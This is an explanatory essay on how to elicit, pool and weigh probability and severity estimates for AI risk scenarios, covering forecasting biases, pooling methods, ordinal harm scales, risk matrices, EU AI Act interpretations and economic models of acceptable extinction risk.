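Adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability but can make it seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a 1982 test of professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a suspension would follow. The typical answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion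 and suspension together. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. The invasion made the suspension more convincing by supplying a reason for it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

A detailed AI scenario can seem more probable than the broader outcome it belongs to, because a good scenario explains how each event leads to the next. A reader who finds a story of AI catastrophe convincing may give it a higher probability than they would have given "an AI catastrophe of any kind" before reading it. The safest order is to ask for the probability of the broad outcome first, and then for the share of that probability that the particular story accounts for.

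The unpacking effect, in which people give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately, comes from the same weakness. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. When other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the total was 73%.

Breaking a question into parts can therefore push an estimate in either direction. Listing ten ways AI could cause a disaster tends to raise the total, because each item reminds people of something they had overlooked. Listing ten steps that must all happen tends to lower it. Forecasters often hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, even when the earlier steps make it almost certain, and multiplying ten slightly low estimates gives a very small number. If asking both ways produces very different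 totals, that is a good reason to ask the forecaster to think again, though it doesn't show which total is right.

### Percentages and odds

The format of the answer can matter even more. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. It then asked people from the same sample for an answer in the form "1 in X", and showed them examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

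This test varied both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. Commenters on the institute's post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about the cause. One suspected the examples, because people who see a list of tiny probabilities are more likely to give a tiny probability themselves. Another suspected the format, because people mostly see odds in settings such as lotteries and mostly see percentages between 5% and 95%. A survey with four versions, using each format with and without the examples, would separate the two effects.

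The same readers wanted the institute to repeat the test on AI experts. Experts' estimates of extinction risk usually appear as percentages, and nobody knows how far they would fall in the other format. Experts' answers might be steadier than the public's, since experts have probably thought about the question more.

In the invented example, a catastrophe has a severity of −1,000, so it would contribute −50 to the expected value at a probability of 5% and about −0.00007 at 1 in 15 million. The other four scenarios together contribute +2.6. The answer format alone could therefore determine whether the expected value is positive or negative. When a group's answer changes this much with the format, its members probably had no settled belief for the survey to measure, and we can have little confidence in either number.

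Bouchard cited the test as a warning about LEAP. Murphy thought this mixed up two problems, because very low probabilities are especially hard to elicit, while LEAP's scenario question concerned the middle of the range. Tereick added that LEAP respondents didn't seem, from their answers, to have found the slow scenario wildly ambitious. Bouchard replied that asking only one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters, just as a drug trial without a control group can't show whether the drug works. This is correct, and Murphy said that LEAP would include experiments on wording.

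### Three ways to pool five forecasts

Suppose five forecasters estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. There are three common ways to combine these estimates into one number.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of forecasters:

(0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 5% + 30%) / 5 = 7.2%

The median is the middle forecast, 1%.

The geometric mean of odds requires a few more steps. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of p has odds of p / (1 − p). To pool n forecasts, multiply their odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back into a probability:

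pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

For the five forecasters, the pooled odds are 0.00744 and the pooled probability is 0.74%. The mean is almost ten times as high.

Odds are used because they treat an event and its opposite alike. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead would give 0.68% for catastrophe and 92.0% for no catastrophe, which leaves more than 7% unaccounted for.

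The three methods respond to different forecasters:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 7.2% | 1% | 0.74% |
| Highest changes from 30% to 60% | 13.2% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Lowest changes from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 7.2% | 1% | 0.30% |

The forecast of 30% accounts for 83% of the mean. The lowest forecast has almost no effect on the mean but can greatly reduce the geometric mean, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other forecasts. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are. This limits the influence of typing errors and wild guesses, but also that of outliers who know something the others don't.

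Real forecasts can be just as spread out. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* pools forecasts from a 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. The pooled annual risk of extinction from AI up to 2100 is 0.12% by the mean, 0.013% by the median and 0.0055% by the geometric mean of odds, after leaving out forecasts of exactly zero. If the annual risk stayed constant, the total risk by 2100 would be about 9%, 1% and 0.4% respectively. Quoting a single "forecasters' estimate" from such a tournament therefore involves choosing a pooling method.

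The best argument for the geometric mean of odds is that when new evidence changes every forecaster's odds by the same factor, it doesn't matter whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose all five forecasters learn something that doubles their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean gives 1.5% in either order. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, updating first gives 11.6% and pooling first gives 13.5%, and it is strange for a group's opinion to depend on that order.

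Jaime Sevilla, who argued for this method in *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds* (2021), has pointed to two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than both the mean and the median. Such comparisons need questions that have already been answered, so they can't show which method works best for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The mean has an advantage for scenario sets. If every forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%, so do the means, and merging two scenarios before or after pooling gives the same result. Medians can fail badly here. Suppose three forecasters divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as follows:

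| Forecaster | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 40% | 26.7% |

The medians add up to only 70%. Scaling them up to 100% would give rapid progress 14%, about half its mean.

Pooling can also hide disagreement. For their main results, Karger and colleagues took the medians of respondents' low, central and high estimates separately. As an alternative, they averaged everyone's full probability distributions. For economic growth up to 2030 in the rapid scenario, economists' range is 1.2% to 5.5% with medians and 1.2% to 6.4% with averaged distributions. The averaged distributions are wider because they include differences between people. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other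 half from each expert's own uncertainty.

None of these methods measures how much independent information the forecasters have. If all five have read the same two essays, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If each has separate evidence that points in the same direction, the pooled forecast should be more extreme than a typical individual forecast, but no average will produce that result.

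### Averaging over uncertain models

One person can also hold several forecasts at once, because they are unsure which model of the future is right. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a widely discussed essay, shows why the choice of average matters in this case. Froolow, a health economist, entered it in a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates of the danger from AI.

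Froolow started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI catastrophe requires six things to go wrong in turn. For example, aligning the system with human aims must be hard, and people must be unable to stop it once it seeks power. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step. Averaging the answers for each step and multiplying the averages gave a risk of 18.7%.

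Froolow argued that this calculation ignored uncertainty about the steps. Froolow simulated the risk 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, because a single low answer makes the product small however high the others are. The geometric mean of odds across the simulations was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline estimate. The ordinary mean was about 9.6%.

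The simulation is a good way to show how widely the possible risks vary, but 1.6% is the wrong summary for someone who has to act on them. In 7.6% of the simulations, the risk was above 35%. As one critic pointed out, these simulations alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the overall risk, if those percentages are taken at face value.

The correct method is to take an arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities, weighted by how likely each model is to be right, just as conditional forecasts are combined across scenarios. Another critic illustrated this with a game in which a player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other was made to land heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player thinks both biases are equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the mean is 25%. Over many games, with a new pair of coins each time, the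 player would win about a quarter.

Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. With a 25% chance of winning, the expected gain is 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of winning and an expected loss of about $11, so a player who relied on it would turn down a profitable game. Sevilla favours the geometric mean for pooling people's forecasts but recommends the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

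Uncertainty about the steps doesn't by itself lower the mean. If the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however widely the answers for each step are spread. The spread lowers the result of a typical simulation, but a few very high results offset this.

Assuming that a forecaster's answers to different steps are independent is a separate problem. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each a 99% chance. Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the mean is 47%. If a simulation picks each step at random from either of them, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most simulated forecasters are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, while Aida and Bjorn are each consistent across all six. The effect is smaller in Froolow's survey, where multiplying each respondent's own six answers gives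 a mean of about 17%, compared with 9.6% when the simulation mixes answers from different people, although missing answers may account for part of the gap.

Froolow conceded that correlation between the steps was the most serious weakness of the method, but maintained that the spread of possible risks matters more than any average. This is right for some decisions. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. All houses of its type might have a 10% risk, or those wired by one bad electrician might have a 50% risk and the rest a 1% risk. A year's insurance is worth the same in either case, but finding out who wired the house is valuable only in the second, because it would tell the owner whether to replace the wiring. Similarly, research into whether AI risk is high or low can be very valuable even if it isn't expected to change the average.

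If the five forecasters are giving noisy readings of the same evidence, there is a strong case for using the geometric mean of odds. If they have different models of how AI will develop, and the reader doesn't know whose is right, the arithmetic mean is the better choice. Disputes about AI catastrophe look more like disagreements between models, since people who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the rest.

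The mean doesn't have to use equal weights, though. Giving each forecaster a weight of one fifth assumes that the one who said 30% is as likely to have the right model as anyone else. A reader who gives that forecaster a weight of 5%, and divides the rest equally among the other four, gets 3.0% instead of 7.2%. It is better to make this judgement openly than to choose a pooling method because its result looks more plausible.

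### Why probability and severity should stay together

An expected value needs a severity for each scenario as well as a probability, and forecasters may disagree about both. Suppose two forecasters estimate the harm from "an AI disaster":

| Forecaster | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| B | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Mean | 10.5% | 505 | 6 |

The average of the two forecasters' expected losses is 6. Multiplying their average probability by their average loss instead gives 10.5% × 505 = 53, more than five times what either forecaster expects. The result is so high because it combines B's high probability with A's large loss, although neither forecaster believes in a disaster that is both that likely and that severe.

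The general rule is

average of (probability × loss) = average probability × average loss + covariance

The covariance measures whether forecasters who give higher probabilities also give higher losses. It is negative here (−47) because the forecaster with the higher probability expects the smaller loss. Pooling the probabilities and losses separately gives the right expected loss only if the covariance is zero. A negative covariance is likely when a scenario is loosely defined, because people who interpret "disaster" broadly will think it more probable and less severe.

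The simplest solution is to calculate each forecaster's expected loss first and then average those losses. A better one, where possible, is to define the scenarios more tightly. A and B seem to have different events in mind, so a survey could ask separately about a severe disaster with a loss of 1,000 and a moderate one with a loss of 10. If A gives these 1% and 0%, and B gives them 0% and 20%, the average probabilities are 0.5% and 10%. The expected loss is then 0.5% × 1,000 + 10% × 10 = 6, the same as the average of their separate estimates. Some recent LEAP questions, such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), specify a minimum size of harm, but forecasters can still imagine very different disasters above that minimum.

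## How can harms and benefits of very different size be put on one scale?

Deaths, financial losses, leaks of private data and damage to democracy are harder to compare than losses of 10 and 1,000 because they don't share a unit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put these harms on one scale by asking 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

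### A five-point scale for AI harms

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, according to how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a future with pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm. These are the descriptions for two of them:

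| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

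Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These percentages can't be added because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under either of the top two risks. The experts may also be more worried than most, since they rated their own specialities and many had volunteered. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also fairly low. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

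### What an average of ranks leaves out

The study summarises each risk with a score called expected severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, explains the calculation with an example. If experts give the five levels 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the score is the average level, weighted by those percentages:

0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

The numbers from 1 to 5 are only ranks, so this isn't an expected value, though it looks like one. Ranks form an ordinal scale, which shows the order of things but not how far apart they are. The runner-up in a race, for example, may be a second or an hour behind the winner. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale, although people who assess risks do both all the time.

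Suppose one risk is certain to cause harm at level 3, and another is equally likely to cause harm at level 1 or level 5. Both score 3.0. But the first risk kills at most 99 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million, so its expected death toll is at least 500,000.

The same thing happens with money. In MIT FutureTech's example, the catastrophic level accounts for 0.25 of the 2.55 points, or about 10%. The ranks can be replaced with typical losses of $100,000 for minor harm, $10 million for substantial harm and $1 billion for severe harm, and with the minimum of $100 billion for catastrophic harm. The expected loss is then about $5.2 billion, and the catastrophic level accounts for 97% of it.

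The study's scores are very close together. Dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 and false information 3.44, which suggests they are about equally serious, yet the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 12.8%. Pragmatic measures lowered the scores by only 0.36 to 0.53 points but cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities almost in half, to 12%.

Saeri and colleagues use the score to rank the risks and to compare the two futures. They don't present it as an amount of harm, and they report the chance of catastrophe alongside the score. They also published their data, so anyone can replace the ranks with other numbers and recalculate the results.

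The scale also has advantages. Few experts could put a dollar value on the loss of a shared sense of reality, but many could judge whether it is more like a local scandal or a civil war. Spreading points over five levels also lets them express uncertainty, which a single rating would hide. The researchers tested the scale on six experts who thought aloud as they used it. The researchers then raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level.

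A magnitude scale also uses small numbers, but gives them a fixed meaning because each step multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Each whole step in earthquake magnitude, for example, represents about 32 times as much energy. Averaging earthquakes still requires converting their magnitudes back into energy first. The average energy of a magnitude 5 earthquake and a magnitude 9 earthquake is that of a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, not a magnitude 7. The financial thresholds in the study come close to a magnitude scale, since levels 2 to 4 each cover a hundredfold range. Level 5 is harder to convert because it has no upper limit, so it covers everything from a million deaths to human extinction, which would mean about 8 billion deaths.

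### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with categories of probability along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often fall in the same cell, and sometimes the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

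Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a grid from an American military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent. A one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is a medium risk, while a ten-pound spill is severe enough to make the second a high risk. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

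Cox found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones, because choosing at random would then give a better ranking. The blog Eight to Late (2009) notes that this pattern is quite common. It also holds for the three harms in the invented example. Suppose an analyst ranks job disruption 3, serious cyber harm 4 and catastrophe 5, and multiplies each rank by the scenario's probability:

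| Scenario | Probability × rank | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|
| Job disruption | 12% × 3 = 0.36 | 12% × −5 = −0.6 |
| Serious cyber harm | 6% × 4 = 0.24 | 6% × −20 = −1.2 |
| Catastrophe | 2% × 5 = 0.10 | 2% × −1,000 = −20 |

The ranks put the three harms in exactly the wrong order.

MIT FutureTech's chart has a similar weakness. It plots expected severity against the chance of harm at level 3 or above, and describes risks in the upper right as needing immediate attention. A risk certain to be level 3 would appear at a severity of 3.0 and a chance of 100%. One split evenly between levels 1 and 5 would appear at 3.0 and 50%, so it would look less urgent despite causing thousands of times as many expected deaths.

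### Three readings of the EU AI Act

How people combine probability and severity can have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the two but doesn't give a formula. Some companies have to apply the definition themselves, for example when they argue that a system used in a sensitive area poses no significant risk and should be exempt from the rules for high-risk AI.

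Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, analyse three possible readings of risk under the Act. Under the expected-risk reading, a regulator calculates the expected value of the harms. A severity-first regulator first applies a severity threshold and considers probability only for systems that exceed it. A probability-first regulator does the reverse.

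Imagine that job disruption and catastrophe are each the main harm from a different AI system. With some invented thresholds, the three readings classify the systems as follows:

| Reading | Test for high risk | Job disruption (12%, −5) | Catastrophe (2%, −1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | Probability × severity of at least 1 point | Not high risk (0.6) | High risk (20) |
| Severity first | Severity of at least 100, then probability of at least 0.01% | Not high risk | High risk |
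| Probability first | Probability of at least 5%, then severity of at least 3 | High risk | Not high risk |

The order of the tests matters here because each regulator sets a demanding threshold for the quantity it tests first and a lenient one for the other. If both regulators used the same two thresholds, the order wouldn't matter, because a system would have to pass both either way.

The expected-risk and severity-first methods agree in the table, but they would disagree if the catastrophe were less likely. At a probability of 0.05%, its expected risk would be 0.5 points, slightly less than that of job disruption, but a severity-first regulator would still call it high risk. Gasiola and colleagues describe this as a blind spot of expected risk, though people who trust the probability and severity estimates may think the lower rating is correct.

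Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach. One of their examples is its ban, with some exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, which applies without any estimate of probability. But legislators who cared about expected risk might have written the same ban, because scanning a crowd interferes with people's privacy every time. A better argument is that severity-first rules can work with ordinal scales, since a threshold requires only a ranking, while expected risk requires quantities. Courts often decide that one right outweighs another without putting a number on either.

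None of the three readings explains every part of the Act. For example, the Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion is much the same. Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act's rules also depend on a system's purpose and the cost of regulating it.

Companies might engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever method gives the lowest risk estimate. A company might report the chance of harm per conversation instead of per year. If that chance is one in a million and people have ten million conversations with the system each year, the system will harm about ten people annually. Another company might collect very little data and report a probability of zero because it has never observed the harm.

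### Putting lives and money in one unit

Economists usually compare deaths with money by studying what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. The economist Charles Jones uses $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, sparing someone a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000.

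The five-point scale sets very different thresholds for financial and physical harm. The financial threshold for level 5, "catastrophic harm", is $100 billion, which is equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million per life. The threshold for physical harm is a million deaths, a hundred times as high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts who all give a 20% chance of "catastrophic harm" could therefore have harms of very different size in mind.

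Dollars are a poor measure of very large gains. An extra $10,000 a year would transform the life of someone who lives on $5,000, but a millionaire would hardly notice it. Economists account for this with a utility function, which converts consumption into welfare.

### How curvature limits the value of growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a utility function to ask how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. The welfare of a person with consumption c is

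u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

or ū + log c if γ = 1, where log is the natural logarithm. Being dead has a utility of zero. The constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive, and γ (gamma) is the curvature, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Jones sets ū using the value of a statistical life, $10 million. A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, so each year of life is worth $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, today's utility is 6 for any curvature. Utility at consumption c is then 6 + log c for a curvature of 1, 7 − 1/c for a curvature of 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for a curvature of 3.

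| Consumption compared with today | Utility, γ = 1 | Utility, γ = 2 | Utility, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 55 times | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.4998 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

With a curvature of 2, doubling consumption adds half a point of utility and further growth can add at most another half, while extinction would remove all 6 points.

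In the first version of Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate exceeds the risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6, so the 10% growth rate is initially higher than 1% × 6, or 6%. The value rises as people get richer, and they should stop running the AI when it reaches 10. If the curvature of utility is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about 33%. If the curvature is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

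The answer also depends heavily on the annual risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12%, which is more than the 10% gain. People should then never start, whichever curvature they use.

In the second version, the extinction risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in three cases:

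| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% comes from a short calculation. Unlimited consumption raises utility from 6 to 7, so if the alternative were no growth, a risk of one in seven would be acceptable, because 6/7 × 7 = 6. But ordinary growth would raise average utility to 6.5 anyway, after discounting (giving less weight to later years), so the acceptable risk falls to one in 14, or 7.1%.

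The last column is much higher because the benefit of longer lives isn't capped the way the benefit of consumption is. Halving the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people can enjoy the second hundred years as much as the first. Unless the curvature is close to 1, the result in this model depends most on whether AI would help people live longer.

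Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model and mostly reach far more cautious answers. For AI that raises growth to 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with a curvature of 1, but 0.28% with 1.5 and about 0.001% with 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28%.)

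Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mostly because Growiec and Prettner assume that life stops having value at a much lower level of consumption. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With a curvature of 1.5, it is worth about 430. People's choices about small risks support a number much closer to six, so Jones's thresholds are more credible.

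Jones's version has the opposite problem. With a curvature of 2, utility reaches zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the formula implies that anyone who lives on less would be better off dead. Many people in poor countries live on less and plainly value their lives. A formula fitted to the average American is therefore a poor guide to how much risk the whole world should take.

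### Value judgements that remain

Jones's model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones notes that many people reject this. If 800 million people died, more than 7 billion would survive and could have descendants, whereas extinction would prevent every future life. A person can consistently accept Jones's equivalence if they believe that people who never exist lose nothing, but someone who cares about future generations or the survival of human culture should accept less risk than the table suggests.

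Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a curvature of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would benefit from longer lives. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born every year, so doubling their lifespans eventually doubles the population. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare and doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve this. That conclusion depends on using total welfare as the measure. Growiec and Prettner point out that maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare can require opposite policies, since a huge population with lives barely worth living may have a large total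 but a very low average.

The result also depends on whose utility curvature and consumption the calculation uses, and a single utility function for humanity hides conflicts between people. In Jones's model, poor people have more to gain from growth and should accept larger risks than rich people. Growiec and Prettner expect the actual decision to fall to a few political leaders and company executives, who may be unusually willing to gamble.

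The severities in the invented example depend on all of these judgements. They make catastrophe (−1,000) 100 times as bad as rapid gains (+10) are good. If catastrophe means that everyone dies, it reduces utility by 6 points in Jones's model. For the 100-to-1 ratio to hold, rapid gains should then add 0.06 points, which is what a 6% rise in consumption would add under any of the three curvatures. If rapid gains meant a tenfold rise, catastrophe would be about 3 to 12 times as bad as the gains are good, depending on the curvature. An author who still wanted a ratio of 100 to 1 would have to argue that extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

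## What changes when probability is multiplied by severity?

An author who makes catastrophe 100 times as bad as rapid gains are good has already gone most of the way to a verdict on the whole set. The expected value of a partition with n scenarios is

expected value = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p is each scenario's probability and s its severity. Here is the invented example line by line:

| Scenario | Probability | Severity | Product | Running total |
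|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow gains | 45% | +2 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Rapid gains | 35% | +10 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Job disruption | 12% | −5 | −0.6 | +3.8 |
| Serious cyber harm | 6% | −20 | −1.2 | +2.6 |
| Catastrophe | 2% | −1,000 | −20.0 | −17.4 |

The running total stays positive until the last line, catastrophe, is added. The four milder scenarios have a combined probability of 98% and add 2.6 to the total, while catastrophe has a probability of 2% and subtracts 20. Catastrophe is 17.5 times less likely than rapid gains but 100 times as severe, so its probability times severity is almost six times as large in magnitude.

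The −17.4 is an average over many imagined repetitions, and none of the five futures has that welfare. In 100 worlds with these chances, 80 would end up better off than without further AI progress, gaining a total of 440 points. Another 18 would lose a total of 180 points, and the last two would lose a total of 2,000. The future will therefore probably be good, even though it is bad on average. The 80% is useful for judging what someone is likely to live through, but anyone deciding how much to spend on changing the odds needs the products of probability and severity, unless they accept one of the objections, discussed later, to letting a single scenario dominate.

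### The break-even probability

The weakest number in the table is the 2%, so it helps to ask how far it could fall before the total changed sign. Call the probability of catastrophe q, and suppose that any probability taken from catastrophe goes to slow gains, which then has 47% − q. The total becomes

expected value = 2 × (0.47 − q) + 3.5 − 0.6 − 1.2 − 1,000q = 2.64 − 1,002q

This is zero when q = 2.64 / 1,002, so the break-even probability is about 0.26%, or roughly 1 in 380. The outlook is good below that probability and bad above it. The break-even probability barely changes with where the freed probability goes. It is 0.28% if all of it goes to rapid gains and 0.22% if all of it goes to serious cyber harm.

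The break-even probability is often more useful than the total because people can agree that the probability of catastrophe is above or below it without agreeing on a number. The five forecasts in the earlier pooling example had a mean of 7.2%, a median of 1% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.74%, which give expected values of about −70, −7 and −5. The choice of pooling method changes the total by a factor of more than ten, but it doesn't change the sign, because all three probabilities are well above the break-even probability of 0.26%. The threshold also helps identify which disagreements between forecasters affect the sign. The forecasters who said 1% and 30% are both above it, but the one who said 0.1% is below it, so it would be worth arranging a conversation between that forecaster and the one who said 1%.

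A break-even probability is only as reliable as the severities used to calculate it. If the catastrophe's severity were −100, the threshold would be 2.6%, and if it were −10,000, the threshold would be 0.026%. Someone unsure of the severity by a factor of ten is unsure of the threshold by about the same factor. The same calculation can give a break-even severity for a fixed probability. At 2%, the outlook is bad if the catastrophe is worse than −130.

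The sign of the expected value also depends on the zero point, which in this example is a world without further AI progress. Hardly anyone can choose that world, so practical decisions compare two versions of the future, and these comparisons have their own break-even points. Suppose a safety rule lowers welfare by one point in every scenario and moves some probability from catastrophe to slow gains. Each percentage point it moves raises expected welfare by 10.02 points, so cutting the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1.9% is enough to make up for that loss, whether the outlook as a whole is good or bad.

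### Optimists who see a real chance of disaster

Many AI researchers hold views with the same structure as the invented example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

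Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% also gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Probability weighting treats all the optimists alike. Their expected values could have either sign, because the survey didn't ask how bad an extremely bad outcome would be. Take an invented optimist with these views:

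| Outcome | Probability | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | +10 | +2.0 |
| On balance good | 40% | +2 | +0.8 |
| Neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 15% | −5 | −0.75 |
| Extremely bad | 5% | ? | ? |

The first four rows add up to +2.05, so the total is negative if the extremely bad outcome is worse than −41. That is about four times as bad as the extremely good outcome is good. In Jones's model, extinction was between 3 and 12 times as bad as a tenfold rise in consumption is good, depending on the curvature of utility. The expected value could therefore be positive or negative, even though this person is optimistic about the direction.

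Another part of the survey asked how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A scenario can be concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these reasons. Such ratings mix probability and severity in unknown proportions, so they can't be used to calculate an expected value.

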